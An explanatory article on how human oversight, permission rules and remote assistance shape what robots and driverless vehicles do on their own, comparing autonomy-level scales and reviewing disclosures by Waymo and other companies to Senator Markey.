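# How Human Oversight and Intervention Limit What Robots Do on Their Own

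## What does it mean for a robot to act on its own?

Robot autonomy is a robot's capacity to carry out a task without a person's help. Self-driving cars, delivery robots, hospital carts, planetary rovers and surgical machines all have some autonomy, but people are still involved in their work. A person chooses the task. Usually, someone with the power to correct or stop the robot also watches it or answers its requests, which engineers and lawmakers call human oversight. An intervention is a single act by which a person changes what a robot is doing or about to do. How much a robot does alone depends on its sensors and software, but also on these people and the rules they work under.

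ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft revision of the international standard for robotics terms, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles objects or positions them. "Actuated" means that it has motors or other powered parts. Under this definition, a robot must have some autonomy. An arm that a person steers from another room at every moment is therefore only a "robotic device", although most people would call it a robot.

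Autonomy is narrower than automation, which covers any use of technology to reduce or remove human work in a task. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that the difference is active decision-making. A welding robot corrects its own motion, but engineers have designed the factory around it so that they can foresee nearly every variation, and a human supervisor steps in on the rare occasions when something unforeseen happens. A delivery robot on a city pavement works in surroundings that nobody has arranged for it, so it has to sense what is there, decide what to do and change its plan when the scene changes.

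Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, defines autonomy relative to a task. An agent, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, is autonomous with respect to a task if it can turn a request for that task into a sequence of actions that successfully fulfils the request, without user intervention. A robot might be autonomous at delivering a parcel to the kerb outside a building but not at delivering it to the third floor. Molina calls the distance between a coarse request ("take me to the airport") and the fine-grained actions that fulfil it (steer, brake, accelerate) the abstraction gap. The wider the gap, the more translating the user has delegated. Autonomy also depends on the range of conditions the agent can handle. A car that drives itself both on a clear motorway and in a crowded city centre has more autonomy than one that manages only the motorway.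 For driverless vehicles, the range of places and conditions the system was designed for, such as districts, weather and traffic, is usually called the operational design domain.

Taken literally, this definition makes a household thermostat autonomous, since it turns "keep the room at 21 °C" into switching a heater on and off without help. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, does not call it autonomous, because its designers wrote the whole decision procedure in advance for a fixed goal and its readings need no interpretation. For Sifakis, an autonomous agent performs at least one of five functions: interpreting what it senses, keeping a model of its surroundings, choosing among goals, planning, and adapting its own behaviour. The disagreement over the thermostat is mostly about words, but the list is useful because a person must supply whichever of the five functions the machine lacks.

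The phrase "without user intervention" raises a more awkward problem. The user is whoever requests the task, and the person who rescues a stuck delivery robot is normally an employee whom the customer never sees. If the agent is the robot alone, the rescue breaks the condition that it act by itself. But Molina lets developers decide where one system ends and the next begins. If they treat the robot and its remote staff as one system, the parcel arrives without user intervention even if the staff steered the whole way. Finding out what the robot did on its own therefore requires counting help from anybody.

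### Ability, permission and practice

People who call a robot autonomous may mean what it is able to do alone, what it is allowed to do alone, or what it does alone in practice. The ability to act alone is robot autonomy, as defined above. Permission comes from laws, owners and operating companies. Practical autonomy is what the robot completes without human help, given the staffing, rules and supervision in force.

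What a robot can do alone, what it is allowed to do alone, and what it does alone in practice can differ widely. In a made-up example, customers order 100 deliveries, and the robot could finish 90 without help. A city rule closes certain streets to it, which removes 20 of the 90. A cautious supervisor takes over on 10 of the remaining 70, although nothing was going wrong. The robot therefore completes 60 deliveries alone. Inferring that it can't do the other 40 would be wrong, because it could have finished 30 of them. If engineers then improved the robot so that it could finish 95, but the five new deliveries were all in closed streets, it would still complete only 60 alone. Repealing the rule would raise that number without any change to the robot.

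Robots may also be allowed to do more than they can. For example, a company may send its robots out in snow that their cameras cannot handle, and the robots then have accidents or call for help.

Some limits are part of the robot's software. In an example from Molina, an autonomous car may refuse a passenger's request to ignore traffic laws because the request conflicts with the system's "own goals". The developer permanently built in these goals, so "own" overstates how far they belong to the system.

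The word autonomy combines the Greek for "self" and "law", as *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* notes. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, traces how its meaning changed. The ancient Greeks applied it mainly to self-governing cities. Kant linked it to people who govern themselves by reason, and later writers extended it to living by desires and values that are really one's own. An autonomous person in this tradition chooses her own goals. A delivery robot may find its own way across a city, but it is still going where somebody sent it. Formosa adopts a more modest sense for machines, in which a machine is autonomous if it follows a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings, without human input in real time. Programming a robot before a trip does not reduce its autonomy in this sense, but even a single instruction during the trip does.

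### Supervisory control

Supervisory control lies between a robot with a full-time driver and a robot with no people around it. A person sets goals and monitors the machine, which handles the moment-to-moment control. The standard account comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain the name in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* by analogy with an office, where a supervisor gives general directives, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the supervisor gets back a summary. A supervisor with more intelligent staff has to take part less.

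The person in such a system has five functions. In planning, she decides what the computer should control and when to shut it down, and breaks the goal into subgoals. In teaching (Sheridan and Hennessy write "instructing"), she turns the plan into commands or a program. In monitoring, she watches the machine carry out its instructions and makes small adjustments. In intervening, she interrupts the automatic control to stop one task and start another, or to act by hand in an emergency. In learning, she uses this experience to improve the next plan. These functions operate on different timescales. Adjustments follow one another at very short intervals, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer interval, and lessons affect planning only slowly.

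Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, gives a longer list that includes a separate step between monitoring and intervening, in which the supervisor discovers that the machine has failed or finished. This step deserves its place because a supervisor can look straight at a failure without recognising it, and so not intervene. Even in the smallest case Sheridan and Hennessy give, a lift operator has to notice a passenger coming before pressing the button that reverses the closing doors.

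Supervisory control began as a way to work around time delays, not to keep machines in check. According to Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, laboratory experiments had shown by 1965 how much trouble people have controlling a distant machine through a delay. They can move a little, wait to see the result, and move again. Giving the machine the fine control offered a way to avoid this. According to *Space Telerobotics* (Fong, Zumbado and colleagues, 2013), steering a robot by hand with live stereo video and force feedback requires a delay of no more than 25 milliseconds, and a signal to Mars and back takes tens of minutes. The ground team for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity therefore sent a sequence of commands each day and collected the recorded data afterwards. The daily plan limited what the rovers did, but they would have done very little without it.

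Teleoperation is direct control of a robot's movements by a person at a distance, though Sheridan uses the word more broadly to include supervised robots. In remote assistance, a distant person sends information or advice to a robot that keeps control of its own movements. SAE (2021), the engineering society behind the best-known scale of driving automation, illustrates the difference with one vehicle passing another. A remote person can drive the passing vehicle through the manoeuvre or send instructions that the vehicle carries out itself. SAE ranks the vehicle as more automated in the second case.

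BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes driving and urgent safety interventions from remote assistance but lets the assistant give the vehicle revised goals. It defines a remote driver as someone with authority to overrule the automated system. BSI thus separates the two roles by whether the person drives the vehicle rather than by how much they decide. An assistant who changes the destination, for example, alters the trip more than a remote driver who steers past a bin.

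Formosa defines three terms for whether a robot has to wait for a person. A person *in the loop* must decide before the robot acts. A person *on the loop* may decide, but the robot goes ahead if no decision comes. When the person is *out of the loop*, the robot acts with no opportunity for human input. The choice among these can change what a robot does in practice without changing what it is able to do, since the same robot will finish more tasks alone if it may proceed when no one responds.

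Engineers also have to plan for when the machine cannot continue and nobody has yet stepped in. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023) describes the usual sequence for driverless vehicles. When circumstances exceed what the automated driving system can handle, the system brings the vehicle into a minimal risk condition, which is a safe stopped state, and the vehicle can request remote assistance. The vehicle reaches that state without human help, but it may well need help to finish the trip.

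### One delivery

The following trip is fictional, and real robots may not work exactly this way. The robot is of an ordinary kind, though, and Gammelli and colleagues count the company Starship's delivery robots among the autonomous robots in use today.

A pharmacist puts a bag of medicines into a small wheeled robot and enters a customer's address 1,200 metres away. She has set the goal and done a little of what Sheridan calls planning and teaching. In the engineering senses of the word, this doesn't reduce the robot's autonomy, because her request defines the task. The robot lacks autonomy only in the sense of self-rule, which it never had.

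The shortest route runs past a primary school. The operating company has closed that street to its robots between three and four, so this one takes the canal path, which lengthens the trip to 1,600 metres. The closure restricts what the robot is permitted to do. The robot may still be able to get past a school at closing time, and it keeps its practical autonomy because there is another route. If the customer had lived on the school street, the same rule would have left the delivery to a person, at least until four.

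Scaffolding blocks the footway beside the canal. The robot stops to one side in its minimal risk condition and sends a remote assistant a picture with two possible ways past, a narrow gap by the wall and a short stretch of cycle lane. She picks the cycle lane, and the robot drives it by itself. This is remote assistance with a person in the loop, and it reduces the robot's practical autonomy because the robot no longer completes the delivery without help. Whether it also shows a limit of ability depends on why the robot stopped. Its software may have been unable to tell if either way was passable. Or it may have found the cycle lane at once but lacked permission to use it, because a company rule requires a human's approval before any robot leaves the footway. The company's log could record both cases in the same words. If the rule instead let the robot proceed after ten seconds unless somebody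 objected, a robot that had already found the way would have continued without help.

At the last crossing, another employee, who is watching the video, sees a cyclist coming fast and takes the controls. He backs the robot onto the kerb, waits, drives it across the road and returns control to it after 40 metres. This time the intervention is teleoperation, and the robot had not requested it. The episode lowers the robot's practical autonomy again but doesn't show whether it had the ability to handle the crossing itself. It might have braked in time, and nobody can tell without replaying the scene in a simulator.

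The medicines arrive at 3:41. That evening an engineer marks the scaffolding on the map, the step Sheridan calls learning, and the next day's robots use the other bank. The robot's practical autonomy that afternoon was zero out of one when counted by deliveries, but 97.5 percent when counted by distance, because it drove itself for 1,560 of the 1,600 metres.

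## How are levels of autonomy classified, and what do they leave out?

Engineers and regulators usually assign a robot a level of autonomy on a scale that ranks systems by how person and machine divide the work. They seldom count what the robot finished alone. Different scales cover different kinds of work, so the same robot can be near the top of one and in the middle of another.

### Ten ways to share one decision

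Most accounts begin with a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely operated underwater robots. They did not think anyone could yet build a fully autonomous robot for that setting, so they described arrangements that would bring some of the benefits without it. Their table took up three pages. Later authors cut it to ten lines, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reproduce in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. In slightly different words, the ten levels are:

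1. The person makes every decision and takes every action without help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always tells the person afterwards.
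8. The computer acts and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

Up to level 5, the computer does nothing until the person responds. From level 6, it can go ahead without a response. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards, so a robot can move from level 7 to level 9 without completing any more by itself.

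The original table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", as Johnson and colleagues point out, but other researchers later applied it to whole machines and missions. The table also had one column for what the human does and another for what the computer does, with arrows showing which steps depended on which. The ten-line version kept only the computer's side. Sheridan himself wrote in 2000 that the published descriptions "have been taken more seriously than were expected".

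### Dividing a task into stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with part of this problem by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage has its own level of autonomy, from low to high. For example, a bomb-disposal robot might scan a road and mark suspicious objects by itself, while a soldier decides what to do about each one and moves the arm. This robot is high on the first two stages and low on the last two. A robot that places a charge by itself after a soldier sends it to a chosen object has nearly the opposite profile, yet a scale with a single number could easily rank the two robots the same.

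Parasuraman and his co-authors also proposed a procedure for choosing levels. A designer picks a level for each stage, estimates its effects on the operator, such as workload and awareness of the situation, and adjusts it. The designer then considers the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action, and adjusts the level again. The ten-point list fits the decision and action stages, and *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, applies it there. But Parasuraman and his co-authors give little detail about what a medium level of automation would be for acquiring or analysing information.

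In 1999 Mica Endsley and David Kaber published a similar division into four functions, which were monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each of their ten levels shares these functions between human and machine in a different way. Writers still confuse these ten-level scales. For example, Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) attributes Endsley and Kaber's level names to a later scale by Beer and colleagues.

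None of these schemes takes account of how hard the job is. A robot that crosses an empty car park unaided would rank as high as one that crosses a forest unaided. During the 2000s, Hui-Min Huang and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed a framework that does consider difficulty, called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). It rates a robot on three axes: the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment, and how much it depends on people. Measures for the last axis include the number of unplanned interventions, the operator's workload and skill, and the ratio of operators to robots. These are close to what one would want to know about practical autonomy. But early versions of the framework gave no settled way to combine the three axes into one level, and it is hard to see how one should decide, for example, how many more unplanned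 interventions to allow a robot because it works in a forest.

Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers (2014) designed ten levels of autonomy for robots that interact with people. They divided a task into sensing, planning and acting, and at each level assigned each part to the person, the robot or both.

| Level | How person and robot divide the task |
|---|---|
| 1. Manual | The person does everything. |
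| 2. Teleoperation | The person plans and directs the robot's movements. |
| 3. Assisted teleoperation | The person steers, but the robot may step in, for example to avoid an obstacle. |
| 4. Batch processing | The person makes the plan and the robot carries it out. |
| 5. Decision support | Both work out plans, the person chooses one, and the robot carries it out. |
| 6. Shared control with human initiative | The robot senses, plans and acts. The person watches and may give it new goals or plans if it has difficulty. |
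| 7. Shared control with robot initiative | The robot senses, plans and acts, and asks the person for help if it has difficulty. |
| 8. Executive control | The person gives a broad goal and the robot does the rest. |
| 9. Supervisory control | The robot does everything while a person monitors it continuously and can override it. |
| 10. Full autonomy | The robot does everything without a person. |

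The Mars rovers that received a list of commands each day would be examples of batch processing. In this classification, "supervisory control" is one narrow level, but Sheridan used the term much more broadly.

The levels do not rank robots by how much human time they use. A robot at level 9 has somebody watching it all day, while one at level 7 might ask for two minutes of help in the morning and work alone until evening. Researchers also disagree about the top of the scale. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a review of robots that help people through social interaction, counts a robot as fully autonomous even when a person has told it to fetch food, if the robot handles each action itself. Beer and her co-authors would call that executive control, two levels below the top.

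### Cars and surgical robots

SAE's standard J3016 classifies the automation of road vehicles, and its six levels are the ones that most people have heard of:

- **Level 0:** the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or brief emergency braking from the car.
- **Level 1:** the system controls either steering or speed, and the driver does the rest.
- **Level 2:** the system controls both, while the driver watches the road and must correct it at any moment.
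- **Level 3:** the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, but someone must be ready to take over when it requests this.
- **Level 4:** the system does all the driving within that domain and also brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by itself when it can't continue.
- **Level 5:** the system does the same wherever and whenever a human driver could reasonably drive.

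At SAE Level 3, the person no longer has to watch the road, as she does at Level 2. At Level 4, she no longer has to take over if something goes wrong. Level 5 removes the limits on where and in what conditions the system can drive. The level depends on what the manufacturer designed the system to do, and performance tests cannot establish it.

Researchers in surgical robotics adapted this scale. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists six grades. Roughly, a robot at grade 0 (no autonomy) only follows the surgeon's hand movements, and one at grade 1 (robot assistance) may also steady or guide a tool. At grade 2 (task-level autonomy) it performs a task that the surgeon has started, such as a row of stitches. At grade 3 (supervised autonomy) it carries out larger parts of an operation under the surgeon's supervision, and at grade 4 (high-level autonomy)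 it carries out a whole operation, following a plan the surgeon has approved. Grade 5 is full autonomy. The grades simplify an international guidance document for medical equipment, which distinguishes who generates options, who selects one, who executes it and who monitors the result. Those are almost exactly Endsley and Kaber's four functions, so using a single grade discarded the detail they had added.

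Most surgical robots on the market are near the bottom of the scale. *Levels of Autonomy in FDA-Cleared Surgical Robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared between 2015 and 2023. It placed 86 percent at Level 1 and 6 percent at Level 3, the highest level any reached. Its scale starts at Level 1, so the Level 1 group may include robots that the six-grade version would put at 0. The survey also counts products rather than operations, so its percentages don't show how often robots at each level are used.

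### One taxi under three schemes

Suppose a driverless taxi comes up behind a removal van that blocks its lane. To pass, it would have to cross a solid line. It stops safely and sends a remote assistant pictures and a proposed path around the van. She approves the path, and the taxi drives it itself.

| Scheme | What its authors classify | Where the taxi belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who makes a single decision | Level 5 of 10 for passing the van |
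| Beer, Fisk and Rogers | Who senses, plans and acts during a task | Level 7 of 10, shared control with robot initiative |
| SAE J3016 | Who drives, and who makes the vehicle safe when the system can't continue | Level 4, one below the top |

The taxi is at SAE Level 4 even while it waits for a human, because it did all the steering and braking and reached a safe stop without help. SAE treats the assistant's answer as advice to a vehicle that is still doing its own driving, so the level would stay at 4 even if the taxi requested advice at every junction. It would fall to 3 if the company relied on her to be ready to take over the driving whenever the taxi requested it.

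Small changes to the question can change a decision's level on Sheridan and Verplank's list. If the taxi sent two possible paths and left the choice to her, the decision would be at level 3. If the taxi could proceed after ten seconds unless she objected, it would be at level 6. When the taxi braked for the van, it consulted nobody, which puts that decision at level 7 or higher. The list ranks one decision at a time, so the taxi as a whole has no level.

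A robot that asks for help can rank differently even on scales that are both based on the car levels. Mirsky adapted those levels for an article about machines that refuse orders. On that scale, a level 3 agent is fully autonomous in some conditions but might ask a human to take over, while a level 4 agent has continuous autonomy that a human can override. The waiting taxi looks more like level 3 because it asks for help, although it is Level 4 on the SAE scale. Li (2019), in *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, uses a loose version of the car levels to build a four-level scale for robots under supervision. A robot at the top level consults human experts when it judges that it needs to, a description that fits the taxi well.

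Classifications also differ in how they treat a person's power to override a robot. In Beer's scheme, a robot does not reach the top level if a person continuously watches it and can overrule it. Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* that the US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets once activated, whether or not an operator can override it. NATO's general definition of autonomy, by contrast, requires a system to function without outside intervention.

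The taxi's autonomy can be described more precisely by naming the tasks it needs help with and who helps, instead of giving a single number. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* uses a definition by Cristiano Castelfranchi, in which autonomy is relative to another agent as well as to a task. An agent that depends on another to complete a task is not autonomous from that other agent for that task. The taxi is autonomous from its assistant when it follows a lane or stops, but not when it has to cross a solid line to get past a van. This description is longer than "Level 4", but the company can use it to see what the assistant is needed for.

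### The case against levels

The most prominent official rejection of levels is *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The board's task force reviewed many studies of levels funded by the Defense Department, concluded that they were "not particularly helpful" to designers, and recommended abandoning levels.

One reason was that a machine on a mission performs many functions at once. A drone may hold its course without help while its crew decides where to point the camera, and the division of work may change again at landing. The drone is then at several levels at once, so asking for "a level 6 drone" doesn't specify much. The other reason was that when the armed forces used levels as milestones in their roadmaps, programmers concentrated on the functions the machine needed for the next level and neglected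 the displays and tools that let operators tell what it was doing. According to the Defense Science Board, this produced brittle designs with gaps that appeared when conditions changed, and the services had to fill them with more people. If so, pursuing a higher level could increase the human help a robot needed.

The board thought that the roadmaps misread Sheridan, whose levels had described who was doing what at a given moment. This argument counts against using levels as milestones but not against using them as descriptions. The board proposed that designers instead examine a system in three ways: by who uses it (from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander), by phase of the mission, and by the trade-offs that automation brings. For instance, an algorithm may produce the best plan for expected conditions but adapt badly to surprises. The proposal was only a candidate, and the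 document swaps the descriptions of two of its five trade-offs, "impact" and "perspectives", from one part to another.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, took up the board's findings and widened the attack. The beliefs that they call myths are:

1. Autonomy is a single dimension.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for development roadmaps.
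3. Autonomy is a component, or "widget", that engineers can add to a machine.
4. "Autonomous systems" really are autonomous.
5. Full autonomy would remove the need for people and machines to collaborate.
6. More autonomous machines simply replace or multiply human ability.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

A single scale of autonomy can't distinguish an able robot that people hold back from a weak robot that needs their help. Bradshaw and colleagues separate self-sufficiency, a machine's capability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. These are close to ability and permission. Their example of an able machine with little permission is the early Mars rovers, which they say NASA managed in detail because failure would have been so costly. They call it over-trust when a machine has a lot of permission but little ability.

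Johnson and colleagues describe a modified version of Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, in which the computer can find options, select one, carry it out and report, but a human starts or approves each step. This system falls a little above the middle of the scale. It is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, since it can do the whole task, but has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness. They also doubt that the levels always rise in order. A computer that filters the options for a person who can't see the rest may have more power than she does, even though offering options seems a lesser role than choosing among them.

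Their alternative is to design for interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other during a task. The designer lists what the human and the computer each do and what each needs from the other to do it. A person who approves an action needs to know the reasons for it and how confident the computer is. The computer needs her approval and any limits on what it may do. The designer can then look at what would be lost if a function moved from one to the other. Suppose the computer no longer waits for a request before selecting an action. It ranks higher on the autonomy scale, but the person can no longer direct the choice or see the options, so she is less likely to catch a mistake. Some dependence is optional. A delivery robot can finish its trip without reporting that it is late, but a hospital ward that is told about the delay can plan around it.

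I expect this analysis to help a designer more than a number does. But Johnson and colleagues argue from worked examples and report no experiment showing that teams using their method built better systems than teams using levels.

### Six forms in place of one scale

*A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 research papers that mention autonomy in the title, abstract or keywords. Only 98 defined the term explicitly, and another 137 implied a definition. A further 238 used it only as a label, as in "autonomous robot". The remaining 27 mentioned robot autonomy only in summaries of other work or were about human autonomy.

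One taxonomy divides robot autonomy into six forms. Operational autonomy is the degree to which the robot runs without human operators intervening. Intentional autonomy is the degree to which the robot pursues goals while running, and shared autonomy requires some intentional involvement from both the human and the robot. Non-deterministic autonomy concerns human involvement before the robot starts. Cognitive and physical autonomy concern what the robot expresses while running. Apparent moral judgement, for example, is an expression of cognitive autonomy.

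The most important distinction here is between operational and intentional autonomy, which Kim and colleagues treat as independent. Many older scales instead assume that if a person does 90 percent of the work, the robot must be doing 10 percent. A drone swarm and a robot under direct remote control can both have low operational autonomy because their operators are heavily involved, but the swarm may also do a great deal for itself, while the remote-controlled robot does little without its operator. The distinction may also explain why one experiment found that people trusted a robot more when it had more autonomy and another found that they trusted it less. Kim and colleagues suggest that the first experiment varied human intervention and the second varied the robot's apparent mental abilities. This is plausible, but confirming it would take an experiment that varied both.

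Researchers mostly use one of the six forms, the operational. It appeared in 178 of the 235 papers with a stated or implied definition, while the physical appeared in four and the intentional in three. (Some papers used more than one.) The taxonomy is therefore more a proposal than a description of current usage. In medicine, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends something similar with four dimensions: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the workflow can proceed without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. A hospital could write such a description for each machine it buys.

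### The defence of levels

Endsley and Kaber have defended the use of levels, and their best evidence is an experiment they published in 1999 along with their own scale. Thirty people carried out a simulated control task at different levels of automation, which sometimes failed. When the automation worked, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the chosen actions, but when it failed, those who had this help recovered less well. Having person and computer generate options together led to worse performance than leaving the job to either one, a result that a designer who thought only in terms of "more" or "less" automation would have had little reason to expect.

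The experiment was a laboratory simulation, and its levels specified who did each of four functions. It therefore supports dividing up the work function by function more than ranking machines on a single scale. Endsley's reply to the critics, *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018), similarly argues that however much designers care about teamwork, they still have to decide which functions the machine will perform, and that levels describe those choices. *Issues in Human–Automation Interaction Modeling* (2018), by Kaber, accepts that existing schemes have shortcomings and favours developing them further.

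The two sides agree on more than the word "myths" suggests. The Defense Science Board also wanted designers to assign functions explicitly to people or computers, and Endsley does not claim that one number describes a whole mission. They disagree mainly about whether the numbers do more harm than good when managers and buyers use them. The critics have the better case where designers are concerned, because a level leaves out most of what a designer has to decide. But a short label is a good way to tell drivers whether they may take their eyes off the road, which is the difference between SAE Levels 2 and 3.

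### Levels and practical autonomy

An SAE level gives some information about practical autonomy. A Level 2 car never drives any part of a trip on its own, even if the driver doesn't touch the wheel for an hour, because watching the road is part of driving. A Level 4 taxi doesn't need anyone ready to drive it, so a company can run it without always assigning one person to each vehicle.

The level does not show how often a taxi stops for remote help. Suppose two companies each run 1,000 trips a day with Level 4 taxis, and a remote assistant is needed on 5 of the first company's trips and 500 of the second's. Measured by trips, the first company's practical autonomy is 99.5 percent and the second's is 50 percent. The level also does not show how large the operational design domain is. A shuttle that circles one car park in dry weather can be Level 4, and so can a taxi that serves a whole city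 at night and in the rain.

Practical autonomy can also change without changing the level, for instance if the second company let its taxis cross a solid line without approval whenever the road was clear. To compare the two companies, a regulator would need to know how many requests the taxis made, how the assistants responded, and which trips the companies had ruled out beforehand.

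## How much help do robots in service get from people?

No one outside the companies can give a figure for how much help driverless cars get from people. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles. All seven declined to tell him, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Their replies describe what the staff may do and, in some cases, how many there are and how fast the connection is. His office released the replies in one file, which begins with Interiano (2026), *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*. For humanoid robots, the evidence comes from product pages, press tests and public demonstrations, some of which had a person at the controls.

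### How a Waymo car gets advice

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has described its remote assistance in more detail than most companies. *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and can't tell which lane they close. The car sends a question to a remote agent, who sees live video from the outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The agent may tell the car which lane is closed, ask it to use a particular lane or, in the most complex situations, propose a path.

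The car stays in control while it waits for an answer. Waymo told Markey in a letter that answers take "a matter of seconds" on average and that the car usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. When an answer arrives, the car's software compares it with what the sensors detect at that moment, and can delay or reject it. In one video Waymo released, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. After the exchange, the agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car. If a car still can't continue, roadside staff may have to retrieve it by hand.

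Some requests for help are more about permission than ability. Waymo's cars traditionally don't drive across private driveways, but in one of the company's examples an agent guided a car to use one to make extra room for a truck on a blocked, narrow street. At May Mobility, remote staff approve or suggest choices that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that gave over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. Roughly half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines. The median one-way delay between car and agent is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. This delay covers only the signal's travel time, and the agent takes much longer to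 look at the scene and choose an answer.

These figures limit how much help the cars can be getting. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, or at most about 106 seconds per ride, which is too little for Waymo's agents to be secretly driving the fleet. The figures don't show how much of that time agents spend helping. They could be giving five 20-second answers per ride, or most of them could be spending most of their shifts waiting. The figures also describe a smaller service than the present one. By August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities, where they kept meeting situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

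Police officers and firefighters help robots in service, as well as remote agents. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to move a Waymo away from the scene of a shooting. He took about 30 seconds to get into the car and then nearly a minute, in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a parking garage. Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI models, relays a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six cases of police officers or firefighters driving Waymos out of the way. Futurism, citing testimony to city leaders, reports that police also helped move stalled Waymos at four or more junctions during a power cut in San Francisco. A count of remote agents' advice would not include the driving that police and firefighters did.

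### What seven companies told the senator

Markey wrote to Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and to six companies that work mainly on passenger vehicles. None of the companies lets remote staff drive the vehicles in normal operation. The companies differ in what happens when advice from remote staff fails and in how much they disclosed about delay.

| Company | Can remote staff move the vehicle themselves? | One-way delay |
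|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | Usually 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from vehicle to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Only with a 2 mph tool for clearing a traffic lane | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | No | At worst 333 ms |

Tesla's staff have the widest powers. According to Tesla's letter, they can change a car's route or destination, restart its systems and move it a short distance forwards or backwards. If everything else has failed, they may take direct control, but only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped and its automated system grants access. Tesla says this allows a car stuck in a bad place to move at once, without waiting for an employee or the emergency services to reach it. Under SAE's distinction between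 driving and advising, taking direct control counts as remote driving, even if it is brief.

Waymo's tool is more limited. If a car has stopped in the traffic lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the wheels at a fixed angle. Waymo had never used the tool outside training when it wrote to Markey. In the same letter, Waymo said that no human can start driving its cars remotely, which is true only if steering a car onto the shoulder this way does not count as driving.

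All seven companies argue that people who advise a vehicle remotely are not controlling it. They say the automated system steers and brakes, decides whether to follow a suggestion and stays safe if none comes. Interiano writes that an Aurora truck whose request goes unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's vehicles come to a controlled stop if they lose the connection during a session. Waymo, which treats its number of requests as a trade secret, concludes that the raw number is "not material" to judging its system because the cars resolve most requests on their own.

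Markey's office answers that a car which often needs human guidance relies heavily on people even if nobody else steers it, and that this undermines the companies' claims of autonomy. It sees the emergency stop as further evidence, because a car that pulls over when it loses contact with its staff and waits for the connection to return evidently needs them to continue.

Both arguments can be right, because the companies are mostly talking about safety and the senator is mostly talking about finishing the trip. A taxi that parks two miles from the passenger's home has done nothing dangerous, but it hasn't taken her home. Practical autonomy depends on how many trips end that way, or would have if a person hadn't answered the car's question. If Waymo's cars do settle most of their questions before anyone replies, publishing the share they settle would help the company's case more than any definition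 of remote assistance.

The companies' assurance that a vehicle will ignore bad advice also deserves some doubt. A car can reject a path that runs through a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist, but it has more difficulty checking the answer to a question it couldn't settle itself, such as whether a lane is closed. Markey's office cites a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information.

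His office's argument about delay is weaker. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote advice. An extra tenth of a second hardly matters to a stationary car whose agent needs several seconds to answer. Delay matters most where a person may take the controls remotely, and Tesla, the company that allows this, did not disclose its delay.

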